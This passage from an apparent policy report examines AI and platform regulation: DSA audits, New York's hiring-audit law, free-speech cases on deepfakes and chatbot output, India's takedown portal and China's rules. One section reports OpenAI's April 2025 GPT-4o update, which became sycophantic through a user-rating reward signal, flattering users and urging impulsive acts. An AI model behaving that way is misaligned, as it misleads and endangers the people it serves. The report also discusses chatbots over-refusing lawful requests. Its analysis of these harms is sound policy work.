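Compact treats this as measurable progress, and some of it probably is. But the second round included services that had not taken part in the first. The shares in each round also add up to 100%, which suggests that KPMG left out obligations on which an auditor refused to give a conclusion. If so, the negative share would fall whenever an auditor gave no conclusion instead of a negative one.

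*Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-liberties group, compares three years of the platforms' own risk assessments for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It finds that the reports for the second and third years are better organised than those for the first, but that their content has not meaningfully improved. TikTok, for example, rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without explaining how it reached that rating.

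ECNL also compared the assessments with the platforms' own statistics. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 of 483,750 appealed moderation decisions, or 51%. TikTok reversed about 43%, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. Both TikTok figures can be true, since people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, and ECNL does not know how many of the appealed decisions were automated. But a risk assessment should explain appeal figures like these, and neither company's did.

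The duties did not stop Meta from loosening its content policy in early 2025 to allow more derogatory language. Meta described the change in its next risk report, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*.

Companies changed more when the Commission pursued them directly. TikTok withdrew a programme that rewarded users for watching videos, which it had launched in the EU without first doing the risk assessment the Act requires. It later made binding commitments on advertising, including a more detailed public archive of its advertisements. On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for poor advertising transparency and a misleading verification badge. Outsiders can check both faults by using the site. The Commission had opened the case two years earlier, and its inquiry into how X manages systemic risks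 was still running when it issued the fine.

### When a company decides whether the law covers it

New York's law covers employers only if they rely solely on the software's output, give that output more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties because they describe their hiring process differently. One employer in the 2024 study published an audit along with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. The law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's view of whether it is covered. Colorado and California will face a version of this problem in January 2027, since their rules also depend on how much the software influences a decision.

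The Digital Services Act mostly prevents platforms from exempting themselves by downplaying their algorithms, because the Commission decides which services to designate based on their number of users. Platforms can still refuse to comply or delay. The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX, both designated in mid-2024, had published no audit by December 2025.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit each audit to the regulator, which would publish them all on one page and keep the old versions. Several employers overwrote the previous year's report at the same web address, which removed the earlier results from public view. A register of audits would still omit employers that claimed an exemption, so the city could require every large employer to file a short declaration, including those that use no such software. A false declaration would be a breach that an inspector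 could prove, whereas inspectors cannot now prove a breach from an employer's silence alone.

### When the audited company pays the auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round of DSA audits to reach negative conclusions on a platform's management of systemic risk. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on the subject, citing the Commission's open investigation, and then hired another firm, BDO. BDO gave no conclusion on any matter the Commission was investigating (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*).

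BDO was following guidance from its industry group, whose members also include EY, KPMG and Deloitte, which together carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The group reasons that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen. That is a reasonable worry for a single audit, but following the guidance as a general practice removes the auditor's judgement from the cases where the public most needs it.

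The New York evidence is less direct. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that marked tools as having "passed", and they could not find a published audit in which it had failed a tool. The auditor may be lenient, or its clients may not publish failures. Auditors have told researchers that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Lawyers may well advise this, since the law's fines of up to $1,500 a day can cost less than a discrimination suit.

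Requiring companies to change auditors every few years would not solve the problem, because X's switch would have looked routine. Having the regulator choose the auditor would help more. Duflo and colleagues (2013), whom Wright and colleagues cite on false reporting by auditors, tested this approach on industrial plants in Gujarat, India. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants went on to pollute less. Smoke is easier to measure than systemic risk, so the gains might be smaller for AI. But an AI company would find it much harder to replace a critical auditor it had not chosen.

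### When no standard defines a pass

An independent auditor still needs a standard to measure against. Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no result employers must reach. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

The Digital Services Act has a similar weakness. Auditors had no settled benchmarks for judging whether platforms met their duty to manage systemic risk, so most checked whether the platform had a documented process. Three recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but none said that a particular feature should have had one. Albert concludes that platforms largely define the standards auditors judge them by.

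Regulators can fill part of this gap without rewriting the law. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors are not binding, but they give auditors specific points to check, such as whether a platform relies only on users stating their own age. For hiring, a legislature could set a minimum impact ratio, but that would give companies a reason to adjust their data or groupings until they reached it.

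EU rules adopted in July 2025 add another check by letting approved academics apply for the largest platforms' internal data. These researchers are not the company's contractors and can choose questions it would rather avoid. They could, for example, draw a random sample of posts that TikTok's software removed, including those whose authors never appealed, and measure the error rate that TikTok's risk assessment did not explain.

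### Weak results and missing results

Local Law 144 has produced weak results, but it only required employers to measure bias, not to reduce it. Its record is strong evidence against relying on disclosure and complaints alone, but much weaker evidence against duties to prevent discrimination, whose effects nobody has yet been able to measure. Colorado dropped its version of such a duty and the EU postponed its own before either took effect, so neither is evidence that these duties succeed or fail.

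The rules on companion services fall between these cases. China's largest AI companies withdrew their custom personas, a much bigger change than any New York's employers are known to have made. The prospect of security assessments and closure orders may explain the difference. But it is too early to tell from provincial regulators' yearly reviews whether the companies now treat their remaining users better. The US state laws on companion chatbots are either about a year old or not yet in force.

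### Data that would settle the question

New York City could estimate how many employers the law covers by requiring a random sample of 400 employers to state whether and how they use screening software. Within a few months, it would know what share of the covered employers publish audits.

Learning whether the audits reduce bias would take longer. Many employers use the same software in New York and in cities without an audit law, so researchers could compare the two over several years. If women's impact ratio rose from 0.80 to 0.90 in New York and from 0.80 to 0.88 elsewhere, researchers could attribute about 0.02 of the improvement to the law. The comparison would underestimate the effect if a provider responded to a New York audit by correcting its product for every customer, so researchers would also need each tool's version number and the date of each correction. Gerchick and colleagues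 found that 86% of the audits lacked even the date on which the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it.

For the Digital Services Act, the most useful evidence would be outside researchers' estimates, made from a platform's data, of how much of a specific harm occurred before and after the platform introduced a measure against it. If they found that platforms with many negative audit conclusions later reduced such harms more than platforms with few, the audits would have been worthwhile. If the conclusions improved while the harms stayed the same, the critics would be right that the duties mainly produce paperwork.

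## Free speech, censorship and who decides

A rule that changes what companies do can still be a bad one if it stops people from saying or reading lawful things. Output rules seem more likely to do this, because somebody has to decide which content may stay online. American courts have blocked both output rules and conduct rules, which casts doubt on the claim by supporters of conduct rules that these restrain companies without restricting speech.

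### How American courts sort the rules

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. It does not bind private companies, so a platform may delete any content, but a state that orders the deletion must justify the order in court. How much the state has to prove depends on the kind of rule.

| Kind of rule | What the government must normally show | Example |
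|---|---|---|
| Restricts speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and a rule no broader than that interest needs ("strict scrutiny") | A ban on misleading videos of candidates |
| Restricts when, where or with what tools people speak, whatever they say | An important interest, and a burden on speech not much greater than necessary ("intermediate scrutiny") | A limit on loudspeakers at night |
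| Makes a seller state plain facts about its product | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim, and no undue burden | A list of ingredients |
| Regulates business conduct and affects speech only incidentally | Usually little more than a rational reason | A ban on hiring discrimination, which also rules out a "men only" job notice |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny. But the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, so an attorney general who accuses a company of passing off its chatbot as a qualified therapist starts from a strong position.

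A court may treat a compulsory label as a plain product fact or as a message the state forces on a speaker. California requires AI companies to disclose what they trained their models on, and a district court refused xAI's request to block that law. xAI's appeal is before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Colorado required social media companies to tell minors how using their platforms affects health, but a judge found that this likely violated the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). A summary of training data resembles a list of ingredients, whereas companies dispute what social media does to children. On that reasoning, California's AI Transparency Act looks fairly safe because it covers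 facts about where a file came from.

### Election deepfakes in California and Minnesota

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", published a video labelled as parody in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor denounced it and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove deceptive posts about candidates when users reported them. AB 2839 banned people from distributing such material. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, and X and the satire site The Babylon Bee later brought their own cases.

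Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655, the removal law, on August 5, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025), and AB 2839 on August 29. He struck down the removal law because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws but does not stop Congress from creating its own removal duties, such as the 48-hour duty for intimate images.

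The judge rejected AB 2839 on free-speech grounds. Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) quotes his finding that it discriminated by "content, viewpoint, and speaker". Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by Kohls's lawyers, reports that he also faulted California for turning to censorship without trying fact-checking or counter-speech. He found the law too vague because the state's lawyers could not say whether Kohls's own video broke it. When the state argued that satirists only had to add a disclaimer, he replied that this would "kill the joke". California appealed in September 2025, the parties had filed their main briefs by March 2026, and the appeal appears to be still pending.

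In September 2026, a federal judge in Montana similarly found that a state law requiring disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content was probably unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Label requirements for political speech therefore do little better in court than bans. A law limited to forged announcements of when and where to vote would be easier to defend because it would not restrict satire or opinion.

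Minnesota's law has survived so far, though no court has ruled on whether it violates free speech. Since 2023 it has been a crime to spread a realistic deepfake shortly before an election without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. A candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or office. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged this law too. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and neighbouring states, upheld the refusal of an injunction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces the opinion at length. Kohls could not sue, because a video labelled as parody is not realistic enough to count as a deepfake under the statute. Franson could, because she had shared the Harris video without a label, but she had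 waited sixteen months and had voted for the law.

Under the court's reading, Minnesota's ban does not cover a clearly labeled parody. India's rules leave open whether the same is true for the comedian who puts a banner on his fake speech. The court's reading is less reassuring for people who share a copy after someone else has cut off the label.

The Eighth Circuit has since refused to rehear the case, and the district court is holding it for possible coordination with a similar suit by X, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The state wants a judge to dismiss X's suit as well, arguing the company faces no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

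xAI also lost the first round over Minnesota's ban on nudification tools because of delay, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), which records that legislators had supported the ban 197 to 1. The district judge faulted xAI for waiting almost three months to sue and did not rule on the free-speech claim. xAI's lawyers object that the ban has no exceptions for consent or safeguards, according to eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. Judges normally consider whether the challenger is likely to win before they suspend a law during an appeal, so the Eighth Circuit's October order is a bad sign for the state, although it does not decide the case.

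### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

Kohls chose his own words and posted his own video, so nobody doubted that he was speaking. When a chatbot writes an answer that no one has read beforehand, it is much less clear whose speech a law would restrict.

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI's output is nobody's speech. In his view, the company that built the model isn't speaking, because it designed the system to say almost anything and cannot predict what it will say. The user isn't speaking either, because they are asking for something they have not thought of. The AI itself has no constitutional rights, and a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, none of whom said the words. Salib, who advises the Center for AI Safety, worries that if outputs were protected, strict scrutiny would defeat laws against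 dangerous ones, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

He still gives AI outputs some protection. People have a right to listen, even to speakers who have no rights of their own, and they use chatbots as tools for writing. Courts would protect those interests with weaker tests. A law treated as a limit on listening would need only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest, while one treated as a limit on tools would face intermediate scrutiny.

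Salib says most scholars disagree with him, though for different reasons. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson think the output is often the speech of the company that created the system. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo made a similar argument about bots and their programmers in 2019. Cass Sunstein focuses on the user, because a government that forbids someone to make a text with AI is regulating a person. Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argue that existing law does not rule out rights for a sufficiently complex AI. Lawrence Lessig agrees that ordinary doctrine would probably protect the output, and sees this as a reason to change the doctrine.

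Salib is most persuasive about answers that surprise even the developer, and less so about those that companies work hardest to control. A developer that trains its chatbot to decline partisan questions, or to describe a disputed war in certain terms, has chosen a message even if it did not write the answer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts for its main feeds as expression, and developers can argue that training a chatbot in this way is also a form of selection.

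The listener's right also looks too weak in Salib's version. If a state banned chatbots from criticising its governor, that would plainly be censorship, even though no human wrote the criticism. Salib could reply that protecting a governor's reputation is not a legitimate interest, but the state would say its aim was accuracy, and under a lenient test judges would have little reason to question that.

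#### What the court decided in Garcia

The best-known ruling on the question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit by Sewell Setzer's mother. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss it, arguing that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together" by a language model are speech, as Legal Newsline quotes her, and that she was "not prepared" to hold that they are "at this stage".

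She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's messages. The law professor Eric Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds the combination odd, but it is close to Salib's position that people can have a right to hear output that is nobody's speech.

Free-speech advocates objected quickly. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression urged immediate review by a higher court, and complains in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge's analysis was cursory. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called the outcome unfortunate in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). The case settled in early 2026, before an appeals court could rule. Conway's order binds no other judge, so the companies can raise the same defence in the lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco.

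### India: a listed set of reasons, and a portal

India's constitution permits reasonable restrictions on speech for eight listed purposes, among them public order, defamation, decency and preventing incitement to an offence. The list does not include falsehood. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court used that list to strike down a section of the IT Act that made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" or annoying messages. The court held that public-order restrictions can reach only incitement, not discussion or advocacy, however unpopular. It also narrowed the safe-harbour provision, Section 79, so that a platform has to remove content only when a court order or an official notification requires it, and only for reasons on the constitutional list.

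The February 2026 rules are in tension with *Shreya Singhal*. They require platforms to block synthetic depictions that are "likely to deceive", but a video can deceive without defaming anyone or inciting anything. The government can answer that the duty covers only content that already breaks some law. If courts accept that reading, the duty adds little to existing law. If they don't, it probably goes beyond what the judgment allows.

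Critics also expect platforms to remove too much. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group, says the shorter deadlines turn intermediaries into "rapid fire censors" (quoted in NewsClick, *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection*, 2026). Gupta's *X Corp vs Sahyog Portal* reports that X received 29,118 removal requests from the Indian government in the first half of 2025. That is about 160 a day, or 20 in every three-hour window, which a large company could read.

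The bigger problem is platforms' incentive to delete posts. Suppose showing a post earns a platform two cents, and losing a lawsuit over it would cost $10,000. Even if the chance of losing is one in a thousand, keeping the post online has an expected cost of $10, or 500 times what it earns. The platform will delete it without much thought about whether it is lawful. Only the person who posted it has a strong reason to object, and until this autumn that person often never saw the official notice.

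#### The cases against Sahyog

JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) explains two ways Indian officials can order removals. The first is Section 69A of the IT Act, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Shreya Singhal* partly because its procedure requires written reasons and review by a committee. The second is a notice sent through the Sahyog portal under Section 79(3)(b), the provision that removes a platform's safe harbour. X asked the Karnataka High Court to rule that only Section 69A gives the government power to block content (Supreme Court Observer's *X relies on ‘Shreya Singhal’ in arbitrary content-blocking case in Karnataka HC* (2025)).

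Justice M. Nagaprasanna rejected the petition on 24 September 2025. He held that Section 79(3)(b) by itself authorises the notices, and wrote that social media cannot be left in "anarchic freedom", as Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground* reports. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* accuses him of paying lip service to the constitution's limits. The criticism has force because officials who can choose between a procedure with a committee and one without have little reason to use the committee.

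X appealed, and the court has asked the government to respond (James, 2026, *Karnataka High Court Issues Notice To Centre On X Corp's Appeal*). On 26 March 2026 the judges listed a challenge by DIGIPUB, an association of digital news publishers, alongside X's appeal (The Quint, 2026, *Karnataka High Court declines to issue notice on DIGIPUB plea*). In Mumbai the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani want the Bombay High Court to shut the portal down (Mahajani, 2026, *Kunal Kamra And Senior Advocate Haresh Jagtiani Move Bombay HC*). They filed six days before the ministry notified the AI rules, so their petitions as filed do not challenge the labelling duties. But the three-hour deadline depends on the same kind of notice. If a court holds that officials have no power to send such notices, the deadline will apply only to court orders. Seventeen older petitions against the 2021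 rules, which the 2026 rules amend, were also pending in the Delhi High Court in late 2025.

### China: one system for fraud and dissent

A Chinese company cannot easily separate consumer protection from political control, because the same regulator enforces both, often in the same documents. The 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. The labelling and companion rules add duties on top of that ban.

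China's labelling rules can help the police trace both fraudsters and political satirists. A hidden label carries the provider's name and a unique number. If someone clones a grandmother's voice to steal money, the police can take the number to the provider and ask which account made the recording. Chinese internet companies must verify their users' identities, so the police can usually identify the account holder. They can trace the maker of a satirical video about a party leader in the same way. An ordinary satirist is also less likely than a fraudster to know how to avoid the label.

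Enforcement figures do not separate the two uses either. When the Cyberspace Administration reports removing millions of items in a campaign against the misuse of AI, it names categories such as impersonation and missing labels but does not publish the items. An invented story that damages a hospital and an accurate but unwelcome story may both count as rumours, and outsiders cannot check whether the removed items were false.

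Checks before launch extend this control to chatbots. Under technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, providers must test a model with two sets of questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The second limit sensibly protects users by stopping companies from refusing everything to be safe. But both sets include political topics, so the test also pushes the model towards approved answers about the country's history and system of government.

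### Do conduct rules avoid the problem?

State of Arkansas' *Response in Opposition to Preliminary Injunction* (2026) defends a law that bars social media platforms from practices meant to addict children as a rule about "companies' conduct on their platforms". The district court found that the law probably violates the First Amendment and is too vague, and the state has appealed, according to State of Arkansas' *Combined Opening Brief* (2026). Another Arkansas law forbade algorithms and design features that could cause a user to attempt suicide, buy drugs or develop an eating disorder. A judge blocked that law too, writing that its provisions "clearly impose content-based restrictions on speech" (MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*). To comply, a platform would have had to decide which posts about drugs or dieting were dangerous.

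Virginia avoided judging content by setting daily time limits for minors on social media. A federal court drew on *Moody* to block those limits in February 2026 (DLA Piper, *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked*, 2026). In June, however, the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio on its law restricting minors' use of social media. In *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling*, Masnick (2026) attributes that decision to exaggerated fears about what social media does to children. None of these laws was written for chatbots, but the Oregon and Washington companion laws that take effect in January restrict similar design features and will probably meet the same objections.

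A duty to prevent harmful conversations can suppress lawful ones even where no court objects. Suppose a companion service hosts a million conversations a day, and a thousand of them involve someone at real risk of suicide. If its filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it flags 900 conversations correctly and 19,980 by mistake, or about 22 false alarms for each correct one. The false alarms might include a novelist working on a death scene or a widow describing her husband's last week. They do little harm if the filter only shows a helpline number, but much more if it ends the conversation or calls a guardian as China requires.

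These losses are harder to see than a takedown. When an official orders a platform to remove a post, the order has a date and identifies the post, and the author may go to court. When a company trains its chatbot to avoid a topic because a regulator might find its safeguards inadequate, nobody issues an order about any particular answer, and the user sees only a polite refusal. In that respect a vague safeguard duty can be more dangerous for speech than a takedown order, because it leaves the decision to a company that faces consequences for allowing too much and almost never for blocking too much.

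Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors at all (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). That remedy would restrict whom the company serves without restricting any particular output, but it would also stop a sixteen-year-old from asking ChatGPT lawful questions about chemistry homework or the news.

Conduct duties that ignore what anyone says pose much less risk to free speech. An employer can compare men's and women's selection rates without changing any message, although xAI claimed that Colorado's first AI act compelled speech. A reminder after two hours lets the user carry on, whereas Virginia's time limits did not. Where a duty must refer to content, legislators could borrow one idea from China's technical requirements and make companies measure how often their systems refuse lawful requests. An independent body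 would have to write the test questions, because whoever chooses them decides what counts as lawful.

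## Which approach reaches diffuse harms

A rule that suppresses some lawful speech may still be worth having if it prevents enough harm. The woman shown in a forged nude can describe what it did to her. Diffuse harms are harder to weigh, because each person loses very little or cannot prove the loss, and often nobody complains.

### What makes a harm diffuse

Nathalie Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, separates the individual, collective and societal harms of AI. Suppose the police use facial recognition that often misidentifies Black people. A man stopped by mistake suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across everyone the system misidentifies. Societal harm damages an interest everybody shares, here that of living in a country that treats its citizens equally, and it affects even people who never pass a camera.

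European law mostly relies on individuals to challenge harmful practices, and Smuha explains why they often don't. Many never learn that an AI system harmed them, like the women the hiring software rejected. She calls this the knowledge gap problem. Others know but have lost too little to act, like a customer whom a pricing algorithm overcharged by $3 (the threshold problem). Still others have agreed to the practice because they gain something from it, even if it harms other people (the egocentrism problem).

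Societal harm also tends to appear late and to build up from acts that each do little damage. McKenna and Hartzog (2023) distinguish cases where scale produces more of the same harm from cases where it creates a different kind. One forged video deceives its viewers, but a million forgeries also make people doubt genuine footage.

Court records show that few of these harms reach a judge. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson et al., 2026) examines 559 US federal court opinions in disputes involving AI. In 217 of them, the only issue was the use of AI in litigation itself, such as a filing drafted with a chatbot. Of the other 342 opinions, 135 concerned intellectual property, 86 consumer protection, and 22 discrimination or bias. The study omits state courts and cases that settled before a judge wrote an opinion. Even so, Yu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the outcomes depend more on existing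 statutes than on where AI does harm.

### What environmental law offers

Pollution causes the same difficulty. A factory's waste may slightly raise the risk of illness for a whole region, years later, without making anyone identifiably ill. EU environmental law therefore does not depend on a victim suing. Smuha describes how authorities must assess a project's environmental impact and let the public comment before they approve it. The European Environment Agency collects and publishes independent data. Anyone can request environmental information from a public authority, and members of the public can challenge certain decisions in court without proving personal harm.

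Smuha proposes similar mechanisms for AI, including published impact assessments, an agency that monitors effects on society, and rights to information, participation and legal challenge. She criticised the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act for leaving most of them out. The final Act lets people complain to a national authority and requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights, but it gives the public no chance to comment on that assessment before the system goes into use.

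Environmental law also deals with harms that several companies cause together. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) points out that Nevada and Oregon normally make each careless party pay only its own share of a loss, but can make one polluter pay for the whole loss. The paper proposes applying the polluter rule when several careless deployers and users of generative AI cause a single harm.

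The comparison with pollution has limits, as Smuha concedes. There is no agreed way to measure damage to the rule of law, as there is for an oil spill. Pollution rarely pleases the people it harms, while the widower looks forward to his evenings with the companion service. A regulator cannot simply set a limit on flattery as it would on sulphur dioxide.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

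The fault came from training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several *reward signals* and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

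OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

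Output rules would have helped as little here as in the widower's case. A duty to test for sycophancy before release would have helped, and OpenAI now says it does this testing. The user trial made matters worse because it measured whether people liked the model, and the problem was that they liked it too much.

OpenAI withdrew the update within days without any legal order, which supports the case for leaving such matters to companies. But the update's flaws were unusually obvious. A change that made a few more people dependent on the chatbot each month would not have stood out over one weekend. The public also has only OpenAI's own account of what happened, which does not estimate how many people acted on bad advice.

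Complaints about GPT-4o continued after the rollback. In November, Fortune (2025) reported seven lawsuits alleging that OpenAI had released the model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o the following month (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*).

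### 50,000 more dependent users and no winning claim

Suppose a companion service with 10 million users releases a slightly more flattering version, and the share of users who are dependent on it rises from 2.0% to 2.5%. The new version has made 50,000 more people dependent, raising the total from 200,000 to 250,000.

Suppose one of the 250,000 dependent users sues. In an ordinary civil claim, she must show that the new version more likely than not caused her dependence (a probability above 50%). The new version caused only 50,000 of the 250,000 cases, so without other evidence the probability that it caused hers is 20%. The same is true of every other dependent user, so all 250,000 claims would fail, including the 50,000 that should succeed.

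Courts have long faced this problem with drugs and chemicals, and they often look at the *relative risk*, the rate of an illness among exposed people divided by the rate among everyone else. The companion service's relative risk is 2.5 divided by 2.0, or 1.25. According to Schachtman Law, a relative risk above 2.0 means that exposure caused more than half of the cases. Its *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* includes a breast-implant ruling that a relative risk of 1.24 was "not worth serious consideration for proving causation". The service could therefore raise dependence from 2.0% to almost 4.0%, adding nearly 200,000 people, and the average user would still lose in court.

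The 20% is an average, and it assumes that the new version made nobody less dependent. If the version ended dependence in 30,000 people and caused it in 80,000 others, the total would still be 250,000, but the average chance that it caused a given user's dependence would be 32%. A user with good personal evidence, such as messages showing that her habits changed in the week of the release, might show a higher chance, but most people would have no such record.

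Even under the EU's new product liability rules, which let courts presume a causal link in complex cases, the claimant must show that the link is likely, and a 20% probability does not meet that standard. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes that the EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but never adopted it.

#### Who can detect the rise

The company can find out what its new version does by running a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the old version and who gets the new one. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

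n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.025 × 0.975) ÷ (0.025 − 0.020)² ≈ 13,800

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The middle bracket reflects how much the two rates vary by chance. The last bracket contains the difference between the rates, and halving that difference would require about four times as many people.

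The two groups total 27,600 people, or 0.28% of the service's users. The company already controls which version each account receives, so it could run the trial fairly cheaply. A single user cannot run one, and an outside researcher who recruited 1,000 people for each group would detect the rise only about 12% of the time, even if the company supplied both versions.

#### Claims by groups and by states

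A group can sometimes prove that some of its members were harmed even when no individual member can prove being one of them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026), the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend calls such cases "probabilistic wrongs". His example is a brokerage whose chatbot steers customers towards products that earn the firm more. An honest chatbot would have recommended those products to 4,000 people, but this one recommended them to 5,000. Nobody can identify the extra 1,000, so he suggests calculating the damages for 1,000 people and dividing the total equally among all 5,000.

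Applied to the companion service, with the harm to each person valued at $2,000, the three possible rules lead to very different bills.

| Rule | Who recovers | Company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each user must prove causation | Nobody | Nothing |
| Courts presume causation for every dependent user | 250,000 people, $2,000 each | $500 million |
| Proportionate damages | 250,000 people, $400 each | $100 million |

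Only proportionate damages match the harm the company did, though they overpay 200,000 people and underpay 50,000. Wilf-Townsend accepts that drawback and reports that courts in mass injury cases have so far been reluctant to use the method. The group would still need the company's trial data to prove the 50,000 figure.

A state can avoid part of the problem because an attorney general suing under consumer protection law usually has to show that a company misled the public, but not that it injured any particular person. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October rely on such laws. They argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They want financial penalties and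 court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). OpenAI replies that no system is perfect and that it has added parental controls and break reminders.

These cases can involve large sums. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had earlier agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. But a deception claim depends on what the company told people, and a service that openly advertises a flattering companion does not deceive them about the flattery. The state would then have to argue that the design was unfair, which would again require evidence of how much harm it did.

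### Five harms and five kinds of rule

The table rates how well each kind of rule could work against five diffuse harms if a government enforced it competently.

| Harm | Marks and labels | Takedowns | Deployment duties | Consumer law | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost trust in evidence | Partly: people can check a file's origin, but many fakes have no mark | Weakly: removing one fake does not restore trust in the rest | Weakly: no single company causes the loss | Weakly: viewers have usually bought nothing | Partly: testers can count how many fakes platforms label |
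| Dependence | No: users know they are talking to software | No: the messages are lawful | Well, if companies must test for it | Partly: covers false claims of safety | Partly: auditors need an agreed measure |
| Group discrimination | No: a label does not change the decision | No: a rejection letter looks lawful | Well: companies can compare groups' results | Partly: covers false claims that a tool is fair | Well, if companies must fix what auditors find |
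| Mass persuasion | Partly: a label shows the source, not the slant | Weakly: most opinions are lawful | Partly: companies can test for slant, but speech law limits the remedy | Weakly: political opinion is not advertising | Partly: outsiders can repeat test questions |
| Mass fraud | Weakly: criminals avoid or strip marks | Well: each item is unlawful and easy to identify | Partly: voice-cloning services can check consent | Well, against companies that help fraudsters | Weakly: criminals do not hire auditors |

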